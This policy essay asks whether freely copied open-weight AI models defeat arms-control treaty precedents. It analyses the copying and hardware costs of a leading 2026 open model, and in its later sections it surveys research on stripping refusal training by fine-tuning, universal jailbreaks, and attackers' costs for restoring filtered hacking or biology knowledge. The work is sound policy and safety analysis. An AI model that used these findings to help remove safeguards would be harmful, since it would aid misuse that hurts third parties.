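# Whether free copying and modification of open-weight AI models defeats treaty precedents

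## The argument, and what a treaty on AI could control

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are published for anyone to download, run and change. Such models pose a problem for proposals to limit advanced AI by international agreement. Supporters of an agreement point to treaties that states concluded after a dangerous technology had already spread. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from nuclear-armed states to pursue disarmament. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and regulates the chemicals used to make them. Under the Montreal Protocol, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents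 the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for AI rules with legal duties and inspections. Critics answer that the comparison fails because a published model is a file that anyone can copy, unlike uranium or a refrigerant.

### What a release hands over

A current AI model takes an input, such as a typed question, and runs it through a long chain of arithmetic to produce an output. The weights are the numbers that determine what that arithmetic does, and a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) has hundreds of billions of them or more. In training, the developer feeds the model a vast quantity of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, but the finished weights fit on a set of disks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,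 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. For any one user, it needs far less computing power than training did. Most of the dispute over treaties comes from this difference, because anyone who holds the weights can skip training.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, to add a skill or change its behaviour. Among other things, developers use it to make a model refuse requests for help with weapons or crime. This kind of safeguard is stored in the model's weights. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model: filters that scan questions and answers, monitoring for abuse, and the power to close an account.

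A closed model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users receive only its answers. The developer can watch for misuse, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up all of these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that safety training is the only protection that continues to apply after release. This claim carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote the paper. But a recipient can undo safety training with further fine-tuning.

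Openness is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their data and code. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of an OpenAI model that way. The company can shut down such a service, but nobody can withdraw the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-way, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

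Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because the developer keeps the training data and much of the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that recipients therefore cannot reproduce the model from scratch. They can alter the finished model as they like, but they lack some of what they would need to make the next one. Licences add little control. The same paper mentions allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the most advanced closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

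### The argument in steps

Critics seldom lay the whole argument out. The fullest version is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, and other writers supply parts of it. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at negligible cost.

Premise 2: The copies run on hardware too common for anyone to monitor.

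Premise 3: Anyone can modify a copy, so the safeguards built into it do not last.

Premise 4: Past treaties worked because the thing they regulated was scarce, was physical, or came from few makers.

Conclusion: The precedents give no ground for hope about a treaty on AI.

Hardly anyone denies premise 1, on copying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to treaty verification, lists it among the limits of the nuclear analogy, and Gomes writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". A commentator in Tech Policy Press comes closest to denying it, arguing that bad actors would still have to fetch an outlawed model from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of those companies. This is true of many users, but the argument works best for those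 who worry treaty-makers least. Bengio and colleagues agree that removing a model from hosting sites is a real barrier to casual misuse, but they add that a motivated actor can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

The sharpest factual disagreement is over premise 2, on hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concede much of the premise, writing that a single copy needs so little computing power that finding the computers it runs on would be extremely difficult. Gomes adds that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed models on consumer machines, where no cloud company can see them. Tse and colleagues deny the premise for the largest models. They write that these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced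 actors. Both claims can be true because they concern different models. The premise is sound for small models and doubtful for the largest, so it can't be tested until it specifies a model size.

Premise 3, on modification, is widely accepted. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) called the usual guardrails easy and inexpensive to remove by fine-tuning. "Anyone" is too strong, since many users lack the skill. But Tse and colleagues explain that this hardly matters, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

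Premise 4 is a claim about history, which Sastry and colleagues in effect accept. They agree that trained models are hard to restrict and want to regulate chips instead, because chips are physical and come from very few makers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz grants the differences that critics cite, including AI's basis in software, the leading role of private firms and the difficulty of verification, but argues that the precedents can still be useful because they supply concepts, help identify approaches that will not work and make ambitious proposals thinkable. This is a fair defence of studying the precedents, but it gives no reason for hope, since a useful lesson may be that an approach will fail.

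Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that a treaty could not control released weights in the way that earlier treaties controlled uranium. To conclude that there is "no ground for hope", the argument needs a fifth premise, that nothing else AI depends on is scarce, physical or in few hands. The "or" in premise 4 makes this fifth premise harder for the critics to defend. If a small number of makers was enough for a past treaty to work, then a treaty on AI needs only one chokepoint, a step that few actors control and that a treaty can therefore regulate.

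A commentary in AI Frontiers supplies and defends the argument's missing premise, that controlling chips cannot make up for the free copying of models. It grants that chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones. But it gives several reasons why controlling them would not be enough. Smugglers already move controlled chips into China. The dominance of a few firms is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips. And if open models that follow shortly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to amass large stocks of controlled chips. Sastry and colleagues reject the premise, though they too accept most of what critics say about copying. They argue that large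 clusters of AI chips are easy to detect, that access to chips is easy to deny and their quantity easy to measure, and that some steps in their manufacture depend on a single company.

### Three things a treaty could govern

Weights already in circulation are the hardest target because no authority can recall them. States could still order hosting sites to remove a model and forbid cloud companies to run it. The commentator in Tech Policy Press argues that this would make the model as unattractive to ordinary firms as anything else sold on the dark web, but admits that US law cannot easily reach facilities and companies abroad. A treaty might close that gap. Other proposals leave these models alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances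 while people go on using present-day AI.

A treaty could instead govern the training of new frontier models, which happens before any copies exist and in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and supervising smaller runs. A milder rule would let companies train any model but forbid them to publish the weights, which could still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Rules on training are also weakened by yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge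 that controls on computing power may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does.

The remaining target for a treaty is large-scale use. Serving a model to millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once, also takes chips in bulk, whether the weights are open or closed. Sastry and colleagues note that inference for all users together takes many times the computing power of training, while an individual user may need very little. Inspectors could therefore find the biggest operators but would miss the small ones. Missing them matters less if the harm grows with the scale of use, but often it does not. For example, a model has to help someone design a dangerous pathogen only once, and the design can then spread without the model.

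Some proposals would cover training and use together. Gomes wants new AI chips to carry tamper-resistant modules that record large training runs and report periodically to an oversight body. Most chips already in service lack such modules and will keep working for years.

### Three meanings of "defeats"

The claim that free copying defeats the treaty precedents has strong, moderate and weak versions, and evidence for the weak version is easy to mistake for evidence for the strong one.

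The strong version of the argument is that no treaty could reduce the risk. To support it, a critic would have to show that training and large-scale use are as hard to govern as the model files, or that the models already public are so dangerous that later ones would add little. Even the AI Frontiers commentary does not go quite this far, since it accepts that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. A treaty that gained time might also reduce some risks for a while.

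In the moderate sense, a treaty could not undo past releases but could prevent later ones. Many supporters of a treaty already believe this. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means, and they doubt that consumer computers could be monitored at all. Sastry and colleagues urge early action for a similar reason. They see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, because information about bomb design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, whereas published weights let a person with moderate expertise use a model without the computing power needed to train it. On this reading, the precedents hold until someone publishes a dangerous enough model, and the dispute is about whether that has happened yet.

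In the weak sense, a treaty would work but have more leakage than its precedents, meaning that more prohibited goods or activity would escape its controls. Under the nuclear regime, North Korea still built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. But leaks of chips and leaks of weights are hard to compare, because a developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while a single leaked file of weights can be copied any number of times. One leak may therefore be enough for controls on that model to fail completely.

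Supporters also disagree about how much leakage of chips a treaty could tolerate. Gomes draws on the Montreal Protocol, which allowed years of transition while new production met stricter standards, and concludes that it is enough to govern new chips and let the ungoverned share shrink. Scher and colleagues think the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share, because a large enough hidden stock could train a dangerous model even if it were a small fraction of the world's total.

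People who agree on all these points may still disagree about whether the treaty precedents apply, because they fear different things. Scher and colleagues want above all to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and a treaty with that aim can leave today's open models in circulation. Someone who mainly fears a criminal group using an existing model with its safeguards removed would judge the same treaty by which models it left in circulation.

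## Kimi K3.1 Pro: what copying and running an open model takes

The critics' first two premises are that copying costs almost nothing and that the copies run on hardware too common to monitor. The strongest model that anyone can download is a fair test of both. In December 2026 that model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it in its own apps and paid service in late October, then posted the weights on 4 November on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights the company had released in July. Much of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports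 that Moonshot also removed hacking data from the training material.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model uses about 104 billion of them to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. This difference is irrelevant to copying the model, but it largely determines how people can run it.

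### Copying

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 TB of disk space at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits, as 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT Home. Lowering precision rounds every parameter, which usually reduces quality. K3 largely avoids this loss because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* explains that the 4-bit files are therefore the intended product, not a version compressed later.

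K3's files on Hugging Face total 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They exceed 1.4 TB because this 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers, and probably also because parts of the model are stored at higher precision. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, so its files should be about as large.

The table shows how these sizes affect copying the model and holding it in the memory of AI chips. The two chips compared are a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory and Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB. The last row covers a compressed version of K3 from Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model locally.

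| Version | Size | Copying time at 1 Gbit/s | Gaming cards needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 175 | 70 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 44 | 18 |
| K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 49 | 20 |
| K3, heavily compressed | 594 GB | 1.3 hours | 19 | 8 |

Downloading the K3 files would take about a day and a half at 100 Mbit/s, a tenth of the 1 Gbit/s that many homes now have. The files fit on a single two-terabyte drive, so each further copy costs only the price of another drive.

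ChatSlide, a software vendor, reported 2,136,775 downloads of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* by 16 August 2026, within three weeks of its release. That figure overstates the number of copies because Hugging Face counts file requests, many of which come from automated systems. But even if only one download in a thousand produced a complete copy, more than 2,000 copies would exist. A private user has also uploaded a duplicate to Hugging Face, so deleting the original would not remove the model from that site. The premise that open-weight models can be freely copied is as true of the leading one as of a small one.

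Moonshot's licence does little to slow the copying. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's official page. K3 also had its own, which lets anyone, free of charge, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. A company that sells access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't prohibit any particular application. Willison points out that the licence for K2, a model from July 2025, added only a requirement to display the name, so Moonshot has since tightened its terms only for large commercial hosts. The terms mainly protect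 Moonshot's revenue, and they would restrict a large cloud company far more than a criminal.

### Running

Storing the model takes only a disk, but running it at a useful speed takes fast memory close to the chips that do the arithmetic. K3 reduces the arithmetic with a mixture-of-experts design. It contains 896 "experts", which are smaller networks inside the model, and for each token it uses 16 of them plus some shared parts. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, compares this to a company with 896 departments that calls in 16 for each job. The other 880 experts still have to be stored, because the next token may need a different 16. The design therefore cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about 27 without reducing the number of parameters to store.

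The 4-bit version would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards or 18 H100s, and every conversation takes up additional memory. H100s usually come eight to a server, so an operator would need three servers. According to 爱范儿, Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips with fast links between them.

Gaming cards would be a poor substitute for a data-centre system because they lack its fast links. A 2025 text preserved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, prices Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 at just under $2,500, so 44 of them would cost about $110,000, not including the machines to hold them. According to 爱范儿, it would take 25 Apple Mac minis with 64 GB each just to hold K3's files, and their separate memories would not merge into one pool.

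Running the model will take fewer chips as chips improve. Dell's version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible. Each B300 has 288 GB of memory, so six could hold the published files. The chips also need not be American. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Ascend systems.

So the best open model is nearly free to copy but not to run well. The first way to run such models on less hardware is to compress them more heavily. Unsloth's smallest version of K3 averages about 1.7 bits per parameter, at some loss of accuracy. Unsloth ran it on four Nvidia B200 chips at 36 tokens a second, faster than people read.

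A slower method is to keep most of the experts in a computer's ordinary memory or on its disk and load them when a token needs them. Unsloth's *Kimi K2*, a guide to the older one-trillion-parameter model, suggests that a compressed version would run this way at about five tokens a second on one 24 GB card with 256 GB of ordinary memory. The free program *deltafin*, by gavamedia, runs K3 on a single Mac by downloading experts over the internet as needed and keeping them on disk.

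This method is slow. The model's 104 billion active parameters take up 52 GB at 4 bits each, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB a second. A computer that fetched all of them from disk for each token would need more than seven seconds per token, or about two hours for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Real programs are faster because they keep the most-used parts in memory, but an agent task that produces hundreds of thousands of tokens could still take weeks. Someone who needs one dangerous answer can wait two hours for it, but can't use this method to run many agents at once.

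The result for premise 2, on hardware, is mixed. Tse and colleagues were right that the largest models take substantial computing power, so the premise fails if it means that any laptop will do. But that doesn't mean inspectors could find the operators. Sixty-four H100s draw about 45 kilowatts at full load, before cooling, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. A mid-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could own such a system, and others could rent one. Most individuals couldn't afford it, but many organisations could, and their equipment looks nothing like the giant data centres that train frontier models.

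### What fits on one gaming card

K3.1 Pro will always have 2.8 trillion parameters, but the hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps shrinking. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that a single RTX 5090 could run open models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to the text preserved by Longterm Wiki. These models had at most about 40 billion parameters. The comparison used two sets of exam-style questions, a composite index of several tests, and LMArena, a site where users vote on which answer they prefer. Epoch cautioned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

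Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from this that any frontier capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". This reads too much into the evidence, because most of the tests consisted of short questions.

 A small model can match a large one on those and still fail at the long, many-step tasks that frontier models now carry out.

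Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's level on one broad index at the start of September 2026. If the pattern holds, a model with similar scores should fit on one gaming card roughly between March and September 2027. Epoch's caveat about tuning suggests that matching K3.1 Pro on real work would take some months longer.

Later figures are consistent with the trend, though they cover less. Tunguz, an investor, reports that Gemma 4 E4B, a free Google model that runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o after 23 months. That comparison rests on a single public programming test, so the worry about tuning applies fully. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 open models on hardware ranging from one RTX 5090 to a server with eight H100s. On the RTX 5090, a 9-billion-parameter model came within five points of the best average score in its class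 without using step-by-step reasoning. On a larger workstation card, a 26-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than a 30-billion-parameter one while using about a twenty-seventh of the energy. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a model uses. The paper tested no closed models, so its results can't be used to update Epoch's estimate of the lag.

The price of a given level of benchmark performance has also fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Part of that fall comes from economic forces such as competition, which make a model cheaper to use without reducing the hardware it needs. The rest comes from better chips and algorithms.

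Small models often gain abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to 爱范儿, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most people who ran "R1" at home were using distilled versions with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had published alongside the full model of 671 billion. Moonshot released no small versions of K3, but its licence allows others to make them. An individual who can't run the leading open model may therefore still get a weaker model distilled from it.

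### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, on whatever hardware that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates it with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, the lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

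The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, was further behind. It scored 323, a level a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier. Raschka's figures for the lag of earlier models at release include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, and show no steady trend.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its own capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, gives about three months for October 2025. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are uncertain, though. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, is about 148 to 159, wider than the average gap.

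Raschka's 64 days and Epoch's four months differ partly because of timing. The lag is smallest on the day a strong open model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better one comes out. An average over several months is higher than the release-day lag because it includes the long waits between releases.

The choice of tests matters more. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. The most likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them, which raises scores more than ability. The private figures may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that sets a model up badly lowers its score. Epoch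 also found larger gaps on particular skills than its general average, with open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months behind on cyberattack skills.

K3.1 Pro's results vary widely by task. In the comparison that 问舟 reproduces, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On a scientific version of the same kind of test, it scored 38.1% against Astra's 68.1%. Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on more than 17,500 real working sessions with K3.1 Pro, put it first among open models and thirteenth overall. A lag of about three months is therefore best read as a low estimate, and six to ten months seems more likely for unfamiliar or demanding work.

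All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A treaty that governed training would apply earlier still, so its parties would have more time to act before an open model caught up than the published lags indicate. The added time would depend on how long developers keep their best models private.

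## Changing a released model: safeguards removed and abilities added

The critics' third premise is that anyone can modify a copy of an open-weight model, so the safeguards built into it do not last. The premise covers both removing refusals and adding new abilities, which is much harder. If a model can already do something dangerous but is trained to refuse, an attacker only has to remove the refusal, which takes little computing power. If the model lacks the ability, the attacker has to train it in, which takes suitable data, skill and more computing power. The evidence that attackers can remove refusals is strong, but the evidence that they can add new abilities is mixed.

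### Safeguards that disappear on release

The developer of a closed model can use filters and account bans as safeguards. It can't enforce these on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, even an unmodified one, because the copy runs on someone else's computers. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off.

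The developer also can no longer repair mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

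Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards) in models from xAI and Google. Those companies can at least patch the weaknesses. The same article describes tests by another nonprofit, SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. An attacker using a model like GLM-5.2 has little refusal training to remove.

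### Removing refusals

Refusals are easy to remove because developers add them after a model has already learned most of what it knows. The model picks up that knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from trillions of words of text. The developer then teaches it to refuse with a much shorter round of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding that such fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

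OpenAI confirmed this on its own model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), company researchers trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and they measure success by how many steps of it a safeguard withstands. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that attackers consistently undo standard methods within dozens of steps. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often claim resistance to thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same models, the best withstand only several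 hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Users have published thousands of open text models with safeguards deliberately disabled.

A user can weaken a model's safeguards without intending harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics and that had performed best in earlier comparisons of tamper resistance. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made the defence ineffective. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could weaken the model's safeguards in the same way, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the change.

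### Adding an ability

The OpenAI study is the most thorough public attempt to make an open model more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that role, using OpenAI's best training methods to produce one version for biology and another for hacking.

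The biology version improved substantially on many tests. It learned to search the web while it worked, and it trained on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. But the paper attributes most of the gain to the lost refusals and the web browser rather than to new skill. The model still fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average.

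The team trained the hacking version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, it completed no attack without hints. It usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached "High" capability. In biology, that label means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, although SecureBio's results point to the same conclusion. The researchers also admit that their training data was small, their software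 tools were simple, and they did no further pretraining, so a determined attacker might do better.

The biology result is decent evidence that a seven-figure budget did not make gpt-oss far more dangerous. The hacking result is a poor guide to current models, because developers have since worked hardest to fix the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss. Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out long computer tasks that gpt-oss could not, so an attacker who starts from it has less capability to add.

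### Keeping knowledge out

If safeguards added at the end of training are easy to remove, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model, and for the others they removed documents on dual-use biology, meaning biology that could help a weapon-maker as well as a doctor.

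The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% passed without further review. A small AI model then classified the rest to determine which to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining text.

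The team measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related subjects, to avoid handling real weapons information. On the harder form of this test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not visibly lower their scores on other subjects.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over some 10,000 steps. The models were still substantially resistant to this fine-tuning, with more than ten times the resistance provided by the best safeguards added after pretraining.

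Running 10,000 steps costs little, though. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same attack on it would take roughly 500 chip-hours at equal efficiency. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2,000, or $20,000 at a tenth of the efficiency. The attacker would need at least as many chips at once as it takes to run the model, and probably several times more, but could rent them for a few days.

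O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier and suggest that data may be a stronger one. Their attack used a collection of 24,453 documents that other researchers had assembled. The collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. It is a fairly harmless stand-in for genuinely dangerous material, which would take rarer expertise to collect. The need for that expertise would stop most individuals but not a state, and a group that succeeded once could publish the altered weights for everyone else.

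Filtering also leaves a model able to use information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An attacker could therefore connect the model to a search engine instead of teaching it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model. This is only partly convincing, since a novice may find a paper but be unable to apply it. But human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a filtered model may search badly too. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

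In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability, even though the company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. The apparent conflict with the filtering result may come from how much data was removed. O'Brien's team tried to remove nearly everything, whereas a model trained on half as much material about a subject can still learn it. OpenAI's comparison also involved two different models, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. I think the two studies together suggest that filtering has to be nearly complete to work, but neither tested that directly.

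Whether filtering works also depends on what the developer wants to keep out. It suits precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus behaves. A model can show general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime, without any special facts, so filtering does not suit them. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the unresolved cases because attackers' and defenders' skills overlap heavily.

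### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro tests that unresolved case on a leading model. The company noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. It traced this to security material mixed into general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

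Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing. It has three attempts at each task. Constantin gives the scores for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
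| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cut the score by only 9.5 percentage points, but this doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the removal, the score would have been 57 points higher than K3's, and with it the score was still 48 points higher. So about five-sixths of the improvement came without the material that Moonshot had identified as the source. Most of the hacking ability apparently comes with skill at programming and long tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

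A less pessimistic explanation is that Moonshot filtered too late. It removed data only from later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien's models were never trained on the excluded material. A developer that filtered from the start might reduce hacking ability more, though nobody has shown this in a model of this size.

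Neither of Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro measures how well the removal survives fine-tuning. Comparison with the version trained without the removal suggests that an attacker could recover about 9.5 points, and much of the necessary material is easy to get. Security researchers publish flaws and working demonstrations, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. There is no such quick check in biology. An attacker might not bother, since 81% is already high. K3 scored only 33.3% on the test, yet UK and US government testers judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

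The removal did put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. Moonshot AI defends the release on similar grounds, arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old code. But a limit defined by other models rises whenever those models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if every developer asks only whether its release adds much to what is already available, a series of small additions can reach a dangerous level without anyone breaking the rule.

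### Which rules could survive release

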